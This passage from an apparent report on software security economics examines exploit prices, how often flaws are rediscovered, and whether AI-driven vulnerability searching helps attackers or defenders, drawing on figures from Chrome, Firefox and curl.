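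Brokers also take a commission of about 15 to 17 percent, according to *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), which bases the figure on accounts from brokers and sellers. A $100,000 sale would leave the researcher with about $83,000 to $85,000.

Labour accounts for only part of these prices. Ablon and Bogart estimated that an average exploit took about a month to find and 22 days to build, which would cost an employer about $30,000. That figure excludes failed searches, equipment and keeping the exploit running as the software changes. Even so, they concluded that most of the price came from scarcity and usefulness. Cheaper AI search can therefore cut much of the cost of an exploit without lowering its price much, unless it also makes exploits less scarce or shortens the time they keep working.

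### When a market in flaws makes users less safe

Economists were studying the trade in software flaws long before AI agents could search for them. Oyama and colleagues summarise Böhme's work as treating information about a flaw as a tradable good in a market with structural failures. The exploit trade has several such failures. d'Antoine (2026), in *Introducing the Half-Day*, notes that buyers generally can't inspect an exploit before paying for it, and that it may lose value while they hesitate. Buyers also can't be sure that the seller hasn't sold it to someone else, because copying it costs nothing.

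Kannan and Telang showed that an unregulated market for flaws can do worse than coordinated disclosure. Suppose a firm buys information about flaws and sells protection to subscribers. If 100 of a program's 1,000 users subscribe, the other 900 stay exposed. The more attacks those 900 suffer, the more a subscription is worth, so the firm gains if the information leaks. Under coordinated disclosure, all 1,000 users could install the fix.

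A bounty programme avoids this problem because the buyer owns the software and can fix the flaw for everybody. A broker that sells attacks is worse for users than the firm in the example, because its sales protect nobody. The result therefore shows that it matters who buys flaws, but it isn't a reason against paying researchers.

According to Oyama and colleagues, Allodi found that exploits on the criminal underground market cost about as much as legitimate bounties or more, and that sellers renewed their stock slowly. Oyama and colleagues infer that a small bounty gives an attacker little reason to change sides. Slow renewal also suggests that criminals did not need a constant supply of new flaws, so few of them might buy if supply suddenly increased.

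### How long a secret lasts

Rediscovery is the independent discovery of the same flaw by two or more parties. In a bounty programme, it produces duplicate reports. It can also make a secretly held flaw useless to its holder, because the second finder may report it.

Suppose access to a target is worth $1 million a year to an intelligence agency. Ignoring upkeep, an exploit that provides this access is worth $6.9 million if it lasts an average of 6.9 years, $1 million if it lasts a year, and $250,000 if it lasts three months, even though the attack is equally good in all three cases.

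Ablon and Bogart estimated how long software flaws stay secret, using records of 207 exploits that one private group had built or bought between 2002 and 2016. Many of the flaws were still secret when the study ended, so they used survival analysis, which accounts for such incomplete records. The exploits lasted an average of 6.9 years after first discovery, with a median of 5.07 years. A quarter lasted less than 1.51 years, and another quarter lasted more than 9.53. The type of flaw, the platform and whether the source code was public made no statistically significant difference, although the sample was small.

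They also measured how much of a stockpile other people would find and publish over time:

| Period | Share found and published by others |
|---|---|
| 90 days | 0.87% |
| One year | 5.76% |
| 14 years | About 40% |

The nine exploits that the group bought from outsiders did worse. By the end, none was still a usable secret in current software, and those that other people published had lasted about 1.4 years on average. Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, gave a similar estimate, with an average life nearer to one year and a maximum of three, according to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*. Nine exploits are too few to be conclusive, but a freelance researcher's flaw may be worth less to a buyer than RAND's average suggests.

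### Higher estimates from public code

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, used public and company records of flaws that people had reported to software owners. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if at least two different parties had reported it:

| Software | High or critical flaws | Rediscovered |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 10.8% |
| Android | 352 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 472 | 14.0% |
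| OpenSSL | 57 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2,679 | 12.7% |

OpenSSL's rediscovery figure also includes medium-severity flaws and is probably too low. The project's records credit only one party with finding the Heartbleed flaw, although two found it within days of each other in 2014, after it had been in the code for years.

Herr and colleagues measured how often any two parties report the same flaw to its owner, while Ablon and Bogart measured how often the public finds a flaw from one private collection. The collection's flaws were chosen because they were useful for attacks, and about 60 percent were in closed-source software. The flaws in the other study were all in open-source projects. Private researchers may also use different search methods, and fuzzing tends to find different flaws from those a person finds by reading the code.

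More severe flaws also seem to be rediscovered less often. Bugcrowd told Herr and colleagues that researchers rediscovered 16.9 percent of its most severe flaws and 28.1 percent of those in the next grade. If fewer people find harder flaws, a collection chosen for quality should show less overlap.

The gap may also be smaller than it looks. An average life of 6.9 years at a constant risk means that about 13.5 percent of exploits die in the first year, more than twice the 5.76 percent that Ablon and Bogart reported for a stockpile. The 6.9-year estimate left out flaws that disappeared when developers rewrote the code and flaws whose fate was unknown. The 5.76 percent figure apparently included them, and it is a median over many years. The true risk for that stockpile probably lies between the two percentages, at or just below the rates for Chrome and Firefox.

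Herr and colleagues could count duplicates only until the owner published a fix, since few people report a flaw that is already public. Their rediscovery rates are therefore more likely to be too low than too high. More than 60 percent of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report, so an owner that fixes a flaw slowly gives other finders more time to use it.

### Ten searchers and fifty

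A small chance of rediscovery adds up when many people search. If each of k searchers has a chance q of finding a given flaw, and they search independently, the chance that at least one of the others has also found it is

chance of rediscovery = 1 − (1 − q)^(k − 1)

With a 1 percent chance each, this is about 9 percent for 10 searchers and 39 percent for 50.

People who run similar models on the same code do not search independently. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and everyone's tools are good at finding the same five. Each searcher has a 20 percent chance of finding each of those five and no chance of finding the other 95. The average chance per flaw is still 1 percent, but anyone who finds a flaw has found one of the easy five:

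| Searchers | Independent, 1% for every flaw | Similar tools, 20% for five flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 20% |
| 10 | 9% | 87% |
| 50 | 39% | Over 99.9% |

The effect on a bounty researcher's income is just as large. With 50 independent searchers who report at once, a finder has a 79 percent chance of being first. If the 50 searchers use similar tools instead, the chance is 10 percent, because an average of ten people find each of the five flaws.

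Rediscovery is a greater risk for someone who keeps a flaw secret than for a bounty researcher. The researcher loses only if somebody reported the flaw earlier, but the secret ends if anybody reports the flaw later or the software's owner finds it. Any flaw that a broker held and Mozilla's AI search also found in Firefox lost much of its value once users installed the fix.

The other 95 flaws in the example are no more likely to be rediscovered than before. A flaw that current models all miss, like the business-logic flaws that every agent failed on in the test by Yang and colleagues, could stay secret for years. A buyer would pay a premium for such a flaw if the seller could show that current models miss it, but each new model can make some of these flaws easy to find.

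### What 2026 shows about rediscovery

There is fairly good evidence that duplicate reports have become more common. Akrites, the clearinghouse for open-source flaws, estimated that 30 percent of the reports it received were duplicates. If each rediscovered flaw in the study by Herr and colleagues had drawn one extra report, duplicates would have made up about 11 percent of reports. The comparison is rough because Akrites also collects less severe flaws and covers different software. Agents also find the same flaws as one another in controlled tests, as they did on the Android apps in MobileCybench.

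Most of the evidence on secret flaws is indirect. AI-assisted searches have found flaws more than a decade old in OpenBSD and Chrome, so age protects a flaw less than it used to. Agents can also search the code around each newly published flaw. For 24 exploits in Ablon and Bogart's collection, somebody had published a different flaw nearby in the code, and nine of those exploits still worked at the end of the study. Fewer would probably have survived if a model had examined the surrounding code after every fix.

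D'Antoine, who runs the offensive security research firm Margin Research, calls a secret flaw in heavily scanned software a "half-day". It works as well as any zero-day for a short time, but the buyer must assume that competitors and the software's owner will soon find it. The buyer may already have the same flaw from another supplier. If the seller used another company's AI model to find it, the buyer has another reason to doubt that it is secret.

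This account is consistent with the arithmetic, but d'Antoine gives no prices or measured lifetimes, and RAND's records end in 2016. The number of published flaws has risen steeply, as d'Antoine notes, but many of them would never have been useful as exploits.

### Prices and sellers in 2026

Public price lists show no clear effect from cheaper discovery. When TrendAI surveyed them in early 2026, Crowdfense's 2024 offers were still the main reference. IRIS C2's top offer in July matched the $7 million that Crowdfense had offered for an iPhone exploit chain. Zerodium's list is now only a historical reference, and Chinese programmes that once advertised prices have mostly disappeared from public view since the rules in China changed.

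AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* argues that better tools will not make the hardest flaws cheap, because each new tool clears out the flaws it can find and leaves the harder ones scarce. AISLE, a security vendor, points to broker prices that rose while tools improved. Crowdfense's offer for an iPhone attack that needs no click did rise from $3 million in 2019 to between $5 million and $7 million in 2024. But that rise came before agents could search well, while phone makers were strengthening their defences, so it can't show how prices respond to AI.

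Theory doesn't settle whether prices will rise or fall either. An agency that wants seven years of access needs about one exploit if each lasts seven years, and 28 if each lasts three months. Each short-lived exploit is worth less, but the agency has to buy many more. Herr and colleagues expected faster rediscovery to shorten the time a flaw stays valuable, but thought scarcity might still raise its price. If AI also makes replacements cheap to build, the price should fall. Suppliers would then make their money from speed and volume, as d'Antoine expects.

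There is also little sign that bounty cuts have sent researchers to brokers. Google cut its basic reward for a Chrome memory flaw, but one such flaw is far from the complete chain that brokers pay most for. The group in RAND's study took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit, often with the help of other flaws, and the exploit might not sell. One team told Ablon and Bogart that customers took 99 percent of its exploits, while another said closer to half. Researchers who can build a complete chain could already earn much more from a broker before the cut, and Google left its top reward for complete chains unchanged.

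Payouts on HackerOne grew in the first half of 2026, which is hard to reconcile with a mass departure. A few specialists could still have left, and they matter most for the hardest flaws. Ablon and Bogart found that the two markets seldom overlapped, because people sold to one or the other for different reasons. Google offers one such reason when it argues that nobody will use a reported flaw against dissidents, and a lower reward doesn't weaken that reason.

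Specialists may be leaving both the bug bounty and exploit markets to work for AI companies. D'Antoine writes that many of the best offensive researchers now help train models for security work at companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. If so, exploit brokers are losing some of their suppliers to these companies, whose models also shorten the life of the exploits that the remaining suppliers sell.

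## Whether attackers or defenders gain

Software owners, bounty researchers and exploit brokers all search the same software for flaws, and AI has made searching easier for each of them. Whether users end up safer depends partly on how many flaws there are. If there are few enough for an owner to find nearly all of them, the owner will probably fix an attacker's secret flaw. If there are far too many for that, the two sides will mostly find different flaws, and the owner's fixes will barely affect the attacker.

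### Sparse or plentiful flaws

People argued about whether finding flaws helps attackers or defenders long before AI agents could search for them. *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, an early paper, pointed out that Internet Explorer 5.5 had 39 published vulnerabilities in 2002, and tried to measure whether finding and fixing so many flaws did any good. The security writer Bruce Schneier argued in *Should U.S. Hackers Fix Cybersecurity Holes or Exploit Them?* (2014) that the answer depends on whether flaws are sparse or plentiful. If they are sparse, every fix leaves attackers with fewer ways in. If they are plentiful, American and Chinese agencies will find largely different flaws, so fixing what one side finds does little to stop the other.

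Schneier thought flaws were plentiful but some were easier to find than others. Several people will find the easy ones at about the same time, so he still favoured fixing almost everything.

Dan Geer, another security specialist, addressed the question in a speech that August and later reposted the argument in *I am the reason we cannot have nice things on the Internet* (2014). Geer believed flaws were scarce enough that the US government could buy them all, by offering ten times any competing bid, and then publish them. The high prices would draw more people into looking for flaws, and publication would make other countries' stockpiles worthless. If flaws were common, though, the plan would only raise costs for taxpayers and software makers. Geer said machine-written code might change the analysis but couldn't say in which direction.

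Suppose a program has 10 flaws and an attacker secretly knows two of them. If the owner finds and fixes nine at random, the remaining flaw has a 20 percent chance of being one the attacker knows, so the attacker has an 80 percent chance of having nothing left.

Now suppose the program has 100 flaws, the attacker knows ten and the owner fixes 50. The attacker is left with no usable flaws only if the owner's 50 fixes include all ten. The chance of that is 50/100 × 49/99 × … × 41/91, or about 0.06 percent, although the owner has fixed more than five times as many flaws as in the first case.

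For a program with many flaws, the chance is roughly

chance that the attacker has nothing left ≈ f^a

where f is the share of flaws the owner has fixed and a is the number the attacker knows. Both changed between the two cases. If the owner fixed 90 of the 100 flaws, the chance would be 33 percent, and getting back to 80 percent would take 98 fixes.

These figures assume that the attacker's flaws are a random sample. If the owner and the attacker run similar AI models, they will tend to find the same flaws. Suppose the 50 flaws the owner fixes are the 50 that current models can find, and the attacker found all ten with such a model. The owner's fixes would then remove all ten of the attacker's flaws.

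Chauvin, in *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, thinks defenders benefit when both sides find the same flaws. This used to be rare because each side examined only a small part of a huge amount of code, but AI can examine all of it. However, attackers can choose to look where defenders don't, and with fuzzing they already concentrate on code that public fuzzing reports show nobody has tested.

Chauvin guesses that Mythos Preview, together with older methods, found 70 to 80 percent of the severe flaws in the code it reviewed. Even if owners fixed all of those, an attacker who searched differently and had ten randomly chosen flaws would have an 89 to 97 percent chance of having at least one that still worked.

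### What repeated scans show

If flaws are sparse, repeated scans should find fewer each time. HackerOne's *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery* argues that the industry long treated flaws as sparse only because its tools found them slowly, so a scan can also find few flaws because the tool is weak.

A steady yield is hard to interpret too, because developers keep adding flaws. In a simple model, the number of flaws in a program settles at

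remaining flaws = n ÷ r

where n is the number of new flaws each month and r is the share of the remaining flaws that the owner finds and fixes each month. With 20 new flaws a month and a tenth of the total fixed each month, 200 remain. If better tools raise the share to a half, only 40 remain. In both cases the owner ends up fixing 20 a month, so the steady yield gives no clue to how many are left.

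The informative period comes after the tools improve. In this example, monthly fixes jump from 20 to 100, then fall to 60, 40 and 30 as they return to 20.

Firefox may have followed this pattern. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025, 60 to 70 in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. A Firefox update at the end of September fixed 76 vulnerabilities, according to Antipov's (2026) Russian news report, *Mozilla насчитала 76 уязвимостей в Firefox*. But that figure covers a single release, while the 423 covers every release in April. Mozilla has also released new versions more often since September, which spreads the same fixes over more releases (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*).

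Mozilla used to group many bugs that its own staff found under one CVE number, and three such numbers in Firefox 150 covered 316 bugs. It now publishes a separate notice for each bug. Braun and Kerschbaumer warn against using CVE counts to measure security, since companies don't have to assign CVE numbers to flaws they find themselves.

Chrome's published counts also seem to fall at first:

| Chrome release | When | Security fixes |
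|---|---|---|
| 149 and 150 together | By 30 July 2026 | 1,072 |
| 156 | October | 353 |
| 157 | 3 November | 213 |
| 158 | Mid-November | 204 |
| Later update to 158 | By 2 December | 229 |

The October figure comes from Arghire's *Memory Bugs Account for Most of Chrome's 353 New Security Fixes* (2026). The next two come from News Wire's *Chrome 157 fixes 213 security flaws, with AI help on 21* (2026) and Arntz's *Chrome patches six critical flaws, two found with AI's help* (2026). The last comes from KBY Technologies' *Chrome 158.0.8127.107* (2026).

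Google was moving to a new version every two weeks during this period, so each version had less time to collect fixes. The last three releases in the table came out within about a month and together contain 646 fixes, compared with an average of 536 for Chrome 149 and 150, so the rate of fixes has not clearly fallen. The steady supply of flaws to fix could come from a large stock of old flaws, from new code, or from better models that find what earlier ones missed.

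A single, nearly clean scan can be misleading, as curl's case shows. Before Mythos Preview examined the code, other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in eight to ten months and about a dozen published vulnerabilities (Stenberg, 2026, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*). The first Mythos scan then found only one low-severity problem, so it looked as if curl had few flaws left (Stenberg, 2026, *curl up 2026 summary*).

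Curl's October release fixed 22 vulnerabilities, including the project's first high-severity one since 2023 (Stenberg (2026), *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*). Anthropic's free scanning service found five more in November, all low severity. Another of its reports had the problem backwards, and the suggested patch would have created the flaw it described.

The answer to Schneier's question may therefore depend on severity. Stenberg writes that curl's options can combine in almost infinitely many ways and that AI tools will keep trying them all, so minor flaws are plentiful. Serious flaws appear to be rare, and curl has had three of high severity since 2021. Attackers mostly want the serious ones. Curl has also raised its threshold for calling something a vulnerability, so later scans will look less productive than earlier ones.

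### As both sides search harder

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. In its simple models, including one of attacks through software flaws, extra investment favours attackers when both sides start low and defenders when both already invest heavily.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side has the same chance p of finding any given one. The owner fixes everything it finds. On average, the number of flaws that only the attacker knows is 100 × p × (1 − p):

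| Each side's chance of finding a flaw | Flaws that only the attacker knows |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 1 |

At first, better tools mainly help the attacker, because the owner has found too few flaws to block much of what the attacker finds. Once each side finds more than half of the flaws, the owner finds most of those the attacker finds. An owner who finds more flaws than the attacker does better still. If there are 100 flaws and the attacker finds half, the attacker has five left when the owner finds 90 percent, compared with 25 when the owner also finds half.

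The program is still not safe in the lower rows. At 99 percent, the attacker has a 63 percent chance of holding at least one flaw that the owner missed, and at 99.9 percent the chance is about 10 percent.

Mozilla is optimistic that browsers can reach the bottom of this table. *The zero-days are numbered* argues that attackers benefited from the gap between what machines and people could find, because an attacker could spend months of expert labour on one bug. Mozilla says it has found no type of flaw that people can find but Mythos Preview can't, and none that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. It concludes that "The defects are finite".

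Even a finite number of flaws can be very large, and Mozilla wrote in May that it had not yet found all the old ones in Firefox. Its claim also depends on people being able to understand the code, which Mozilla warns may change as AI writes more of it. Agents still miss many business-logic flaws, so Mozilla's experience with a browser may not apply to a company's billing system.

### What favours defenders

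An owner has the source code and can scan a change before releasing it. Google already does this for Chrome, and as of May, Mozilla planned to do the same for Firefox. Flaws are easiest to remove at this stage because users don't need an update and the fix doesn't show attackers how to break into older versions.

Layers of protection also help defenders. Mozilla says an attacker usually has to combine several flaws to take over Firefox, even if one is critical or high-severity, because each website runs in its own confined process. If an attacker has an independent 50 percent chance of having a working flaw for each of three layers, the chance of getting through all three is 12.5 percent. Halving the chance at each layer reduces the total to about 1.6 percent.

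Owners can also remove a whole class of flaws at once. Researchers sent Mozilla several attacks that escaped Firefox's confined process by altering prototypes, the shared templates from which JavaScript objects take their properties. Mozilla froze prototypes by default instead of fixing each route separately. When its staff later read the logs of their AI search, they saw that the change had blocked many attempts at this attack.

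How much a memory-safe programming language such as Rust helps defenders depends on the software. Of the 353 flaws fixed in Chrome 156, 163 were memory corruption bugs and 125 involved using memory the program had already released. Memory-safe languages prevent most errors of these kinds, which made up 82 percent of the total. In curl, such a language would probably have prevented only 14 of the year's 81 vulnerabilities, or 17 percent. Google has added many protections to Chrome's existing C++ code but expects their benefits to shrink within a few years, so it is gradually moving to Rust.

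### What favours attackers

An attacker needs only one working route into a system, while its owner has to close all of them. A browser's layers of defense weaken this advantage, but much of the world's software has fewer layers.

AI also makes flaws easier to exploit. Few vulnerabilities lead to attacks today, and Chauvin thinks this is mainly because attackers lack the time to write exploits for the rest. If attackers get tools as good at writing exploits as Mythos Preview, Chauvin expects them to exploit every flaw they can.

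Breaking into a particular company's network takes skilled labour too. If an intrusion costs $2,000 in labour and a small firm's data is worth $500 to a criminal, the attack isn't worthwhile. If an AI agent can do the same work for $50, the firm becomes a profitable target, even though its software is no worse than before. Chauvin considers these intrusions a bigger long-term problem than new flaws, because finding and fixing flaws does nothing about stolen passwords or poorly configured systems.

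Defenders can also use exploits, mainly to prove that a flaw matters and decide what to fix first. This saves them some checking, but they still have to install the fix.

### The patch gap

The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible and users running it. During this gap, attackers can use the fix to attack anyone who hasn't updated. An n-day is a flaw that is public or fixed but still open on machines that haven't been updated, whereas a zero-day has no fix.

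Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues that defenders can no longer assume they have time to install a fix after a flaw becomes known. AI has also made it easier to find new flaws by studying published fixes. Stenberg writes that whenever curl announces vulnerabilities, "an army of AI-using researchers" immediately searches for similar mistakes and for gaps in the fixes. Attackers can run the same searches without reporting what they find.

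Chrome's release changes are an attempt to shorten the gap. Google is moving from a longer cycle to a new version every two weeks, with security updates every week, and is testing two security updates a week. A fix that is ready at a random moment waits, on average, half the time between releases:

| Time between releases | Average wait | Including five days until the user restarts |
|---|---|---|
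| Four weeks | 14 days | 19 days |
| Two weeks | 7 days | 12 days |
| One week | 3.5 days | 8.5 days |
| Half a week | 1.75 days | 6.75 days |

The five days are an assumption, but they show why Google is also working on restarts. Chrome downloads updates in the background but installs them only when the browser restarts. Getting this user to restart two days sooner would save more time than moving from one update a week to two, which saves 1.75 days.

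Since Chrome 150, the browser has restarted automatically on Macs when an update is waiting and no window is open. Google is also developing a way to replace parts of the browser while it runs, which would make most restarts unnecessary. Some users still wait longer than the table implies. Google announced that Chrome 157 would reach people over "the coming days/weeks".

Open-source projects can hide the explanation of a flaw but not the fix. Mozilla normally keeps its detailed bug reports private for several months after a release. Curl now handles low and medium severity flaws in public, and Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly more time to use them. It keeps high and critical severity flaws private for that reason.

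### How often attackers use flaws

Only a small share of known flaws ever lead to a recorded attack. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have used. According to Chauvin, it added about 240 in 2025, when about 48,000 new vulnerabilities became public. That is about one addition for every 200 new vulnerabilities, or one for every 17 of the roughly 4,000 rated critical. These ratios are rough because the catalogue also gains older flaws and can include only attacks that somebody noticed.

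Many attacks begin before or soon after a flaw becomes known. VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploitation, found that, among flaws first seen in attacks in 2025, attackers had used 28.96 percent on or before the day of publication. Attackers began using the other 71 percent after publication, when faster updates could have protected people.

Pesoli and colleagues collected other figures. Google's threat researchers counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, nearly half of them in products for businesses. In Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches, 20 percent of breaches began with an exploited flaw, 22 percent with stolen or misused passwords, and 16 percent with phishing. Mandiant, a security company that investigates break-ins, put exploitation at 33 percent of the cases where it could identify how the attacker got in. Verizon and Mandiant see different victims, which may explain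 much of the difference.

The 90 zero-days are less than a tenth of the number of flaws Google fixed in two versions of Chrome, so attackers evidently don't need a large supply of flaws. Chauvin attributes the gap to a shortage of labour, which AI could end. Pesoli and colleagues emphasise that attackers have cheaper options, such as stolen passwords and flaws that are already public. If they are right, cheaper discovery will increase the number of flaws found more than the number of zero-day attacks.

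The 2026 counts of AI-found flaws don't yet show whether attackers or defenders gain. In Chrome 157, 21 of the 213 fixes credited AI tools from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Anthropic's researchers received credit for ten fixes in the next update, in early December. Google had not reported attacks on any of the 229 flaws in that update, but the flaws had only just become public, and Google could report only the attacks it knew about.

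### What outside researchers add

Paying an outsider to report a flaw does little for users if attackers would never have found it or the owner would have found it first. In *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) tested how much the flaws found by outsiders, owners and attackers overlap. They used 25,358 valid reports from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, and 6,066 from Firefox. The records end in September 2022, before AI agents could compete.

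Outsiders sent 48 percent of the valid Chromium reports and 30 percent of those for Firefox. Their reports differed significantly from the internal ones in severity, type of flaw and part of the browser. Google's staff most often reported errors at the boundaries of a block of memory, while outsiders most often reported the use of memory already released. Outsiders also sent more of the critical reports. Bounties therefore added to what the browser makers' own teams found.

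The match between outsiders and attackers was less close. Atefi and colleagues could identify 37 Chromium flaws and 18 Firefox flaws that attackers had used:

| | Flaws that attackers used | Flaws that outsiders reported |
|---|---|---|
| Chromium, in the version most people run | 100% | 78.9% |
| Chromium, high severity | 71.4% | 45.3% |
| Firefox, in the version most people run | 88.9% | 57.5% |
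| Firefox, critical severity | 62.5% | 25.8% |

Atefi and colleagues conclude that programmes should encourage researchers to look for the flaws attackers favour. But the table doesn't show that attackers and bounty researchers find different flaws, because an attacker who found the same mixture as a researcher would use only the severe ones in widely used versions. Memory-boundary errors were the most common type among the flaws attackers used in both browsers, and they were also among the most common in outsiders' reports. The finer comparisons are weak because they rest on only 18 and 37 cases.

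The 37 don't include the flaws that bounties kept away from attackers, because a fixed flaw can no longer be used against people who update. So it would also be a mistake to divide 37 by 25,358 and conclude that only one report in 685 mattered.

The study also bears on Schneier's question. Outsiders rediscovered about 9 percent of the flaws in the released versions of both browsers, many of them within days of the first report. The rate then dropped and stayed low for a long time. This suggests that a small number of flaws are easy to find and a larger number can stay hidden for years. A new AI model mainly increases the number that are easy to find.

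How much an owner loses by closing its bounty programme depends on who would still report bugs without it. In April 2026, Mozilla fixed 41 bugs reported by outsiders, more than it had fixed from all sources in a typical month of 2025. Without a bounty, it might have missed some of those bugs and still received reports of others.

Curl still receives plenty of reports without paying, but a less famous project might receive none after it stopped paying. Attackers don't need a bounty programme, so closing one deters only researchers, much like the entry rules that Oyama and colleagues modelled. Curl had been using AI tools for months, including one from the security vendor AISLE, when somebody reported the high-severity flaw that it fixed in October, so scanning had apparently not replaced outside reports. AISLE says AI made curl's bounty obsolete, because the project now scans its own code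 with AISLE's product.

### Volunteer projects and old devices

AI tools can help some defenders and hurt others. Some executives at large technology companies told Mozilla's Bobby Holley that they expect to move thousands of engineers to AI-assisted security work for months, according to TechSpot. Holley warned that many open-source maintainers have neither the staff nor access to the strongest models. Their code is public, so attackers can scan it as easily as Mozilla scans Firefox. In the calculation above, a browser maker may already be in the lower half of the table, while a volunteer project with a growing backlog is near the middle, where the attacker gains most.

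Even a fast maintainer can't update every copy of its software. Stenberg describes a meeting with a large US power infrastructure company that had found an old copy of curl's code library, with several known vulnerabilities, on its Windows machines. The company asked the curl project to update it, but another application had installed the file, and only that application's maker could replace it without risking a crash. Thousands of Windows programs include the library. If 1 percent of curl's roughly 30 billion installations never received October's fixes, 300 million would remain open to attack.

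Many routers, cameras and industrial machines rarely receive updates, and some can't be updated at all. Owners of critical systems also have reason to be wary of updates, since a faulty one can do as much damage as an attack. Chauvin cites the 2024 CrowdStrike incident as an example.

For such devices, a published fix can make things worse. Fixing a flaw reduces the number of machines at risk only if

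u × x < r

where u is the share of machines that never get the fix, x is the chance that attackers use the flaw once the fix is public, and r is the chance that they would have used it if nobody had published a fix. Suppose x is 50 percent and r is 5 percent. For a browser that 2 percent of users never update, the left side is 1 percent, so the fix helps. For a router that 60 percent of owners never update, it is 30 percent, and publishing the fix puts six times as many machines at risk as keeping quiet.

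AI helps attackers turn a published fix into an attack, which raises x, and find the flaw without the fix, which raises r. If r rises to 40 percent, fixing the router is the better choice again, but most of its owners remain exposed. *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (Schneier on Security, 2026) predicts that attackers will concentrate on old software of this kind if defenders can find its flaws but can't reliably patch them. A bounty for another router flaw would do little for those owners unless the manufacturer also replaced the devices or found a way to update them.
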